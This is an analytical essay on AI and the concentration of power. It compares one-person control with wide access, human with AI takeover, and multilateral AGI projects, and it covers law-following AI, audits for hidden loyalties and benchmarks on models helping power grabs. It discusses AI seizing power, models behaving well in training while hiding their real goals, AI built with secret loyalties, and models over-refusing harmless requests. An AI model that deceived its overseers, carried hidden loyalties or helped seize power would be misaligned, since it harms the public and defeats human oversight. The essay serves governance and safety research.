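Part of Sen's explanation supports Herd. Chinese officials exaggerated their harvests, and at one point the government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. A truthful AI could have corrected that error.

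The other part supports cousin_it. Sen argues that elected governments prevent famines because voters and newspapers would otherwise punish them. He also points out that preventing a famine is usually cheap, because famines affect a small and very poor part of the population. Past rulers have let people starve when feeding them would have cost little, so it isn't safe to assume that a ruler will treat people well once generosity becomes cheap. But relief still cost these rulers something, and some would have had to admit that their policies had failed. Democracy also doesn't guarantee material welfare, as Sen acknowledged when he criticised India for tolerating chronic hunger.

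### Nobody has held secure, unlimited power

| People studied | Who could stop them? | Did they need other people? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders in experiments | Nobody during the game | Yes, in the rest of their lives |
| Managers | Their superiors, the courts | Yes |
| Past dictators | Plotters, rebels, foreign armies | Yes, for soldiers, officials and workers |
| Leopold II in the Congo | Belgium, which took over the colony in 1908 after an international campaign | Yes, to collect rubber |

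Fear has often made rulers cruel, while dependence on other people has given them a reason to be considerate. Powerful AI could remove both. Herd focuses on the loss of fear and cousin_it on the loss of dependence, so they draw opposite predictions from the same historical record. No past case can show which loss would matter more, because no ruler has experienced both.

In the closest experiments, participants are freed from fear for only an hour and still depend on other people. No one has ruled for centuries, which is how long Herd's process of moral improvement might take.

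### Three standards for a good future

Herd calls a future good if the people living in it approve of it overall and thoughtful people today would too. This definition combines at least three standards, which can lead to different judgments.

The first is material welfare. A benevolent ruler could easily meet it by giving everyone health, comfort and leisure. 80,000 Hours also accepts that most people might live far better than today's richest people, if the ruler allowed it.

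The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are dominated, and therefore unfree, if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that never happens. A slave with a kind master, for example, is still unfree. Under one-person control, everyone except the ruler is in that position by definition. The ruler could promise never to interfere, but nobody could enforce the promise. People doubt the elite's promise of redistribution in Acemoglu and Robinson's model for a similar reason, because the elite can take it back. A ruler could free people from domination only by giving others the power to overrule his or her decisions, which would end one-person control.

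The third standard is the chance to correct moral mistakes. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. A well-meaning Roman emperor might have fed everyone and never questioned slavery. The treatment of AI systems could be a similar blind spot today, if some of them turn out to be conscious.

In principle, a benevolent ruler could do well by this standard. The commenter on *How to make the future better* points out that a wise dictator could use AI to create new ways to support moral progress, and that AI persuasion might ruin public debate even if power stayed widely shared. But correcting mistakes would depend on the ruler's curiosity. In a society with many centres of power, people who spot a mistake can persuade others and change policy without the leader's agreement.

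Approval is a poor substitute for these standards, because a ruler could manufacture it. Herd says a ruler could use AI to make everyone think highly of the ruler, and that this need not be very harmful in itself. By the second standard, though, it would be one of the worst things a ruler could do, because people would lose even the ability to object. It would also remove the criticism that Herd expects to improve the ruler.

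Herd's estimate of 90 to 99 percent is therefore most plausible as a forecast of material welfare, though it is still a guess. People cannot be free from domination for as long as one person has control.

### Rule by a person or by an AI

Tom Davidson compares a human takeover with a takeover by misaligned AI in *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he describes as rough notes. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, whereas developers try to reward AI for being honest and kind. He therefore expects AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

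But the AI systems and people who seize power would not be typical, so Davidson's first version of the comparison depends on the spread of possible values as well as their average. Suppose we score values from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), and that people average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, while AI systems average 60 with a standard deviation of 30. If only those scoring below 30 seize power, the people who do so average about 26 and the AI systems about 14. AI systems would have better values on average, but those that seize power would have worse values than the people who do, because AI values are much more uncertain.

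Davidson then argues that this version is too simple. If an AI seized power, that would mainly show that its training to obey and cooperate had failed, and it might still care about human welfare. A person who seized power would probably be narcissistic or callous, and could be vengeful or sadistic. An AI with strange goals might destroy everything people value, but it would have less reason to make them suffer. He leans towards preferring an AI ruler to a human one, even if the AI had seized power.

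His best counterargument is that developers increasingly train AI on tasks that a computer scores automatically, which rewards getting things done more than kindness. An AI trained mainly on such tasks might use the future for something with no human value.

Commenters on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* argue that a capable AI could behave well throughout training whatever its real goals were, so its behaviour there is weak evidence about what it would do with power. Some also think AI is much more likely than a person to cause human extinction, which would end any chance of recovery. A human ruler can die or change their mind. Davidson's supporters answer that the ruler would use AI to avoid death and secure their position, which would make human rule much less reversible than in the past.

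Whether rule by one person is preferable to rule by AI depends heavily on which outcome someone most wants to avoid. Extinction seems more likely under AI, and deliberate cruelty seems more likely under a human ruler. A person who considers permanent torture worse than extinction could prefer AI rule even if it were more likely to kill everyone.

Comparing human takeover with AI takeover could also affect whether people try to prevent coups. If a human takeover destroyed 10 percent of the future's value and an AI takeover destroyed all of it, a coup that ruled out AI takeover would look worthwhile to anyone who thought an AI takeover was more than 10 percent likely. But a coup leader can stay in charge only if the AI obeys. If it does, developers have probably solved much of the problem of controlling it, and an AI takeover was already less likely. The coup would then have prevented much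 less harm than it seemed to.

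## Whether spreading control of powerful AI is safer

If many people were given powerful AI, the future would not depend on one ruler's character. cousin_it favours this, while Herd thinks it would be more dangerous than one-person control. Both would rather have neither, but Herd suspects these may be the only realistic options.

### The most reckless owner

Herd's argument is about AI that obeys its owner and can invent weapons or build better AI. He thinks wide access to today's models probably makes the world safer. A rifle gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, so millions of people can own one without endangering the whole country. AI that can improve itself has no such limit. If many people owned it, the outcome could depend on whoever was most willing to use it destructively. Attacking first might also be an advantage, so even peaceful owners would have a reason to fear waiting.

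Defences would have to work against every kind of attack. A cure for engineered diseases would not stop tiny assassination drones, and Herd expects new weapons to keep appearing. Governments could try to prevent misuse by monitoring everyone with enough chips or manufacturing equipment to be dangerous. But as the equipment became smaller and cheaper, they would have to watch people more closely, until whoever ran the surveillance had the power that spreading control was meant to prevent. Herd accepts that many parties might share control of the surveillance system, perhaps using encryption and AI monitors that report only real threats, but he finds existing proposals badly underdeveloped.

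More owners would also mean more chances for someone to build AI that escapes human control. Herd says he would be undecided between concentrating control of powerful AI and distributing it widely if it weren't for this risk.

cousin_it replies that the ability to threaten the whole world is a moving target, because everyone else's technology advances too. If someone made a virus in a basement, another person's AI could find a cure. Police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone, and the National Security Agency's AI could stop a hacker. Only powerful countries can build nuclear weapons even now. cousin_it expects ordinary people to use their AI mostly for self-reliance and small-scale resistance to power, but concedes that someone might find a weapon with no defence.

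In two of these three examples, the defender is a government, probably with better AI than the attacker. Herd objects that anyone strong enough to stop every dangerous project could also crush any opposition. So cousin_it's world is safe partly because power in it is unequal. It could still be much better than one-person control if several strong governments or agencies restrained each other, or if citizens with weaker AI could make repression difficult. A lot depends on how large a lead the strongest AI can have before other people's AI can no longer limit what its controller does.

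### A worked example

Suppose N people hold powerful AI, each has probability p of attempting a catastrophe, and defences stop a share d of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^N

If a million holders of powerful AI each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of making an attempt, we should expect about 100 attempts. If defences stop 99.9 percent of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 9.5 percent. If they stop 99 percent, it is about 63 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how good the defences would need to be.

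| Holders | Chance that each makes an attempt | Expected attempts | Share to stop for a 10% total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | None |

The number of independent holders of powerful AI depends on what the AI costs to run and who can switch it off. A million customers of one company are not independent holders if the company can monitor them and cut them off.

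The chance that someone tries to cause a catastrophe depends on how many people want to and what they expect to happen if they try. Fear of detection could deter them, while fear that someone else is about to attack could make them more likely to try.

The share of attempts that defences stop is the hardest input to estimate, because one gap could affect every attempt. A 10 percent chance that attackers would find a weapon nobody can stop would raise the total risk from 9.5 to about 19 percent, even if defences stopped 99.9 percent of attempts with other weapons. Herd's point that defences must work in every domain is about this kind of gap.

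The risk also depends on the period. If the 1 in 10,000 chance of an attempt were annual, the risk would be 9.5 percent in one year and 63 percent over ten years, unless defences improved.

A total risk of 10 percent would match the top of Herd's range for a permanent catastrophe under a single ruler. But an attack and a tyranny may not be equally bad. People could recover from an attack that killed millions, while a secure tyranny might never end. An attack that killed everyone, though, would be worse than most tyrannies.

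### When one remedy makes another danger worse

The balance between attack and defence probably differs between domains. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity (*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, 2026). He argues that when programming becomes very cheap, companies will no longer have to choose between adding features and fixing flaws, and even a small hospital will be able to afford AI security staff around the clock. Attackers may still benefit first if they adopt new tools sooner.

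He is less sure about biological weapons. Attackers need materials and equipment as well as information, but many people may be able to get what they need for a biological weapon. He sees restrictions on what AI models will answer as a temporary measure, because freely available models will eventually give the same information. In the meantime, governments could improve vaccines, protective equipment, early detection of outbreaks and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would make wide access to AI safer without limiting who can have it.

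Barak argues more broadly that a remedy for one danger can worsen another. For example, restricting the best AI to governments and trusted companies would make terrorist attacks harder but concentrate power. He imagines job losses turning the public against AI, followed by a terrorist attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and restricts all new models to AI companies and national security agencies. China begins a secret project of its own, and eventually one side thinks it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first, though neither side set out to cause a disaster.

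Barak therefore prefers narrow restrictions aimed at risks that people can measure. In *All Watched Over* (2026), he notes that governments have used real threats to justify taking away freedoms, as when the United States hunted for Soviet spies in the McCarthy era. This is a good argument against broad emergency powers, but waiting until a risk can be measured is dangerous if the first clear measurement is a successful attack. Barak also works for a company that makes money by selling wide access to AI, although he says his views are his own.

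### Between one person and everyone

Most serious proposals fall somewhere between a single ruler and unrestricted access for all.

| Arrangement | Who could overrule whom | How it could become one-person control |
|---|---|---|
| Several rival companies | Governments can regulate all of them, and customers can switch | One company gets far ahead, or a head of state takes control of them all |
| One national project | The government can overrule the project's director, and courts and the legislature can overrule the government | The director or head of state uses the AI to ignore everyone else |
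| A multilateral project | Member governments can block one another's major decisions | The country that hosts the data centres seizes them |
| Broad access with limits on dangerous uses | The provider can cut off users, and the government can overrule the provider | The provider keeps its best AI for itself, or the government restricts access in an emergency and never restores it |

Rival companies have a commercial reason to expose each other's misconduct and to sell their best models, which leaves the rest of society better equipped to resist any one of them. But competition can also make companies neglect safety. cousin_it, who wants AI to be widely owned, thinks that in a contest between a few powerful owners, those who care least about ordinary people would probably win, because looking after people takes resources. This worry is strongest once the owners no longer need customers or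 workers.

A single national project would end the race between companies in the same country. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers this option for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any work a person can. A merged project might increase the American lead over China, but it might also prompt China to merge its own projects and try harder to steal American technology. The merged American project would have fewer systems to protect, but each would be a more valuable target.

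The national project would also have no competitors able to check its AI for hidden loyalties, and it would be less independent of the government than private companies are. A law could require it to let other companies adapt and sell its models, but it could stop as soon as the policy changed, whereas a private company would lose business if it stopped sharing its products. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, and says that nobody should be very confident that it would do more good than harm.

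An essay on the dangers of centralisation compares a single successful project to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner enough power to rule the world and corrupts even people who want to use it for good. The essay argues that people behave fairly well partly because they depend on many others who have about as much power as they do, and that great power frees them from that pressure. The project would also attract people who crave power. Having several projects would help, though even three might be too few if the people controlling them colluded.

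The essay is deliberately one-sided, but it argues that anyone who builds such a project should first face what they would be doing to everyone else, not that nobody should build one. Facing this might improve the decision, but it wouldn't restrain a leader who had already done so and didn't care.

### A project owned by several countries

A multilateral project would try to keep the advantages of centralisation without letting one country control the resulting AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project with nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban the training of the most advanced models outside the project and hire one or more companies to develop AGI.

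The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as how the AI should behave and whether to deploy it, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. For these, the United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight founding members.

Votes would mean little if one member could take the AI. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, so the plan gives the leaders of every founding member access to switches that shut the data centres down. It also divides the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) among the founding members, so that using them would require the consent of two-thirds. Forethought isn't sure this is technically possible. The US government might also disable the switches on its own territory, or copy the weights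 while the AI was running.

Other members could threaten to withhold the machines needed to make advanced chips. That threat would weaken once the United States had enough chips, or had AI that could help it make its own.

This plan is modelled on Intelsat, an international organisation that built and owned a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats Intelsat as proof that countries can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance. Intelsat is weaker evidence that countries could keep sharing control of powerful AI, because owning communications satellites would not have let one member overpower the rest.

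Forethought also argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than one democracy, because few democratic leaders want to rule as autocrats and the others would oppose one who did. A coalition would still offer some protection if its members declined together, but less. V-Dem already counts two of the coalition's nine proposed founders, the United States and the United Kingdom, as democracies in decline.

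### Access that depends on the danger

AI companies already sell broad access to their AI while limiting dangerous uses. Forethought suggests different rules for different abilities. It proposes that several government bodies supervise AI that designs weapons, and that AI that finds software flaws go first to the people who protect critical systems. A company's employees and outside auditors would have access to its best research AI, so that executives can't use it to give AI systems secret loyalties that nobody else could detect. Forethought also argues that nearly everyone should have AI that is good at political strategy, because it is most dangerous when only one side has it.

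This seems better than a single rule for all AI, but the same model may have all four abilities. The provider would then have to distinguish between uses, which is hard because finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it. Whoever decides which uses are legitimate would also have considerable power over everyone else.

### Racing to protect democracy

Supporters of a national project often argue that a democracy must build superintelligence before China does. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this argument's assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. But they argue that the same assumptions make racing self-defeating.

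If China believed an American project would leave it defenceless, it would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. Losing control of an AI powerful enough to defeat every army would be disastrous for the country that built it, and a race would leave less time to learn how to control it. Even if the United States kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls this danger a "snap coup".

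Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as it believes the other will too. In their example, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0.

If a country thinks the other will hold back with probability q, holding back has an expected score of 10q and racing has an expected score of 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is better if q is greater than 1/9, so it can be the better choice even when the country thinks the other will probably race.

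The result depends on how much a country expects to gain from winning. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, holding back would be better only if q were above 1 in 2. If it were worth more than 10, each country would do better by racing whatever the other did. The game also treats each country as a single player, but the end of American democracy would be a loss for most Americans and perhaps a gain for a president who expected to control the AI. The leaders most likely to abuse superintelligence could therefore have the strongest reason to race for it.

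Trust would require inspections, which Katzke and Futerman expect to work because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Barak is more doubtful, since developers might disguise the training of a new model as the ordinary use of an old one. This concern seems stronger now that the companies developing the most advanced AI also sell it to more than a billion people, often using similar chips to develop it and to run it for customers. Barak adds that very intrusive inspections could concentrate power.

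### AI that puts the law above its commander

Even a badly designed arrangement would be safer if the AI refused to help anyone seize power. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey the law. O'Keefe, in an interview with Lawfare, uses the term "AI henchmen" for the opposite kind, agents that are perfectly loyal and will break the law for the person they serve. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that AI will obey the law, even when ordered to break it, before giving it any government power.

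Current models fall far short of that standard. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models, which refused only 23.6 percent of requests for help with a power grab. They were more reluctant when a whole society would lose power, but refusal rates ranged from 1.3 to 35.2 percent across models.

Studies also found that AI models follow more ordinary rules unreliably. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models under identical conditions and found a gap of 46 percentage points between the most and least compliant. Demands from managers caused large failures, which is worrying because a plotter would probably be the AI's superior. Stating the rule in the model's standing instructions was not enough to ensure compliance. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) found that giving models the text of European law helped but did not guarantee compliance,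 and that larger models were no more compliant than smaller ones.

Instructions can also make models more or less likely to obey the law. In *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), AI agents chose copyrighted material much less often when told to obey copyright law. When told to ignore legal limits, models with downloadable weights broke the law much more often, while closed models changed less. These studies give no reason to assume that a model would disobey its commander just because an order was illegal, though none of them involved a coup, and developers could train military AI much more carefully.

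An AI's obedience to the law can also help an autocrat. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority, or that had a justified exception. The models refused 75.4 percent of the time, often while discussing what was wrong with the rule.

The refusal rates in *PowerBench* and *Blind Refusal* aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different requests and models. Still, a model that often helps people take power and usually refuses to help them evade unjust rules would be useful to a new dictator. The government a developer operates under may also influence what its model refuses. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), which includes tests of four Chinese models, evasive responses made up 23 percent of political answers in Chinese but only 2 percent in English.

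A leader may not need to break the law to take control. Orbán's party had the votes to rewrite Hungary's constitution, so AI that obeyed the law would have helped enforce the changes. Forethought considers three ways for AI to decide what to do when a president and a court disagree about the law, and each gives someone dangerous power. If the AI followed the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, the writers could have intentions nobody else knew about. If it always deferred to a court, the judges could use it to take over. If it relied on its own judgement, it might act on a loophole that no person had noticed.

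Law-following would therefore work better alongside limits on how AI can be commanded. Forethought suggests requiring several officials to approve large military operations by AI and letting a court veto unlawful orders. More speculatively, a country could ban AI weapons from ever firing on its own citizens, leaving human soldiers to deal with any uprising. That would preserve the soldiers' ability to refuse orders, as long as the country still had enough soldiers.

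### Suppliers, legislatures and auditors

Buying military AI from several companies would make it harder for one of them to seize power by building products that are secretly loyal to it, unless the companies all used the same AI to design their products. But having several suppliers also makes it easier for a government to replace one that refuses to cooperate, as the Pentagon did when it turned from Anthropic to OpenAI, so this arrangement is less effective at protecting citizens from the government itself.

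Barak puts more hope in giving legislatures, courts and the press AI as good as the executive's. He argues against relying on AI to recognise a power grab and refuse to help, because a model working on secret military tasks has little information about the wider situation. He also doesn't want AI deciding when to leak classified information. But he thinks AI could be excellent for inspections. It could read every document, so officials couldn't hide misconduct in a large volume of paperwork, and inspectors could erase its memory afterwards, making it safer to show it secrets.

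No legislature has yet tested this against an executive trying to take power. It would help most where the obstacle is a lack of information or staff. Congress has lost much of its power over the president, according to V-Dem, even though many of his actions were public, and better AI would not make members of his party want to oppose him.

Outside auditors could look for hidden loyalties before a government used an AI system. Forethought wants them to have access to the model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it. Developers could also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model, which would reveal later tampering but not a loyalty that was already in the model. There is still no reliable test for a loyalty that a well-funded company has tried to conceal.

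Imperfect safeguards could still prevent many takeovers. Forethought argues that many potential plotters are opportunists, who would seize power if they had an easy chance but wouldn't spend years creating one. Safeguards are also easier to agree on while nobody knows who will have that chance. A determined head of state might remove the safeguards, but doing so would at least alert other people.

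### Powers that an autocrat could inherit

In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar of Forethought said that measures such as auditing AI for hidden loyalties might only shift the risk from one potential ruler to another. An audit could stop a company's chief executive from secretly controlling the army's AI, but it would not stop a president from openly ordering the army to use AI loyal to the president.

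Government oversight of AI companies could do harm. Officials might need the power to inspect models, block releases and decide who may use the most capable systems. A would-be autocrat could use the same powers to deny AI to opponents, or to punish companies that refused to help, as the Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company leader has a 4 percent chance of taking over and a head of state has a 6 percent chance. If strict oversight halves the first risk to 2 percent but raises the second by half, to 9 percent, the total risk rises from 10 to 11 percent. With these numbers, oversight reduces the total only if it raises the head of state's chances by less than a third.

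That is a reason to divide oversight rather than leave companies alone. Auditors could report to the legislature and courts as well as the president, and a decision to block a model could require a judge's approval. Hadshar prefers measures that guard against anyone who might take power, such as giving legislators, judges and investigative journalists the best AI, and making companies and governments disclose more about what their AI can do. These measures would also make it harder for an official to misuse oversight unnoticed.

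### State control and the survival of democracy

The case for putting powerful AI under a democratic government is that voters, courts and legislators can overrule the people who run it. If democracy then breaks down, one person could gain control of the most powerful AI without having to seize it separately. The risk of state control therefore depends partly on how likely democracy is to break down.

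Estimates of the chance that the United States becomes authoritarian in the next ten years range from about 0.7 percent in Treisman's V-Dem model to about 16 percent if the record of declining democracies gets a 20 percent weight. At the lower figure, the danger of private companies misusing AI or losing control of it could easily be the greater concern. At the higher figure, a national project would need very large benefits to justify the risk. Neither estimate includes the effect of the project itself, which would make control of the government far more valuable and could give the government's leader the means to keep it.

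Private ownership wouldn't remove this risk, because a government that no longer obeyed the courts could seize the companies. But the government would have to take control of several organisations, whose staff might resist, leak information or delay. A multilateral project would add foreign governments that could still say no. These obstacles matter most if they delay the government long enough for an election or a court to remove the leader.

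The government that creates an AI project may not be the one that controls it when the AI becomes powerful. A president who respected the courts could spend four years building a national project, then hand it to a successor who did not. Rules that rely on the president's good faith would fail at that point. The multilateral plan partly allows for this by making its treaty temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. But by then one member might already control AI powerful enough to let it ignore the others, so the protections would have to work before the members knew which of them would remain democracies.
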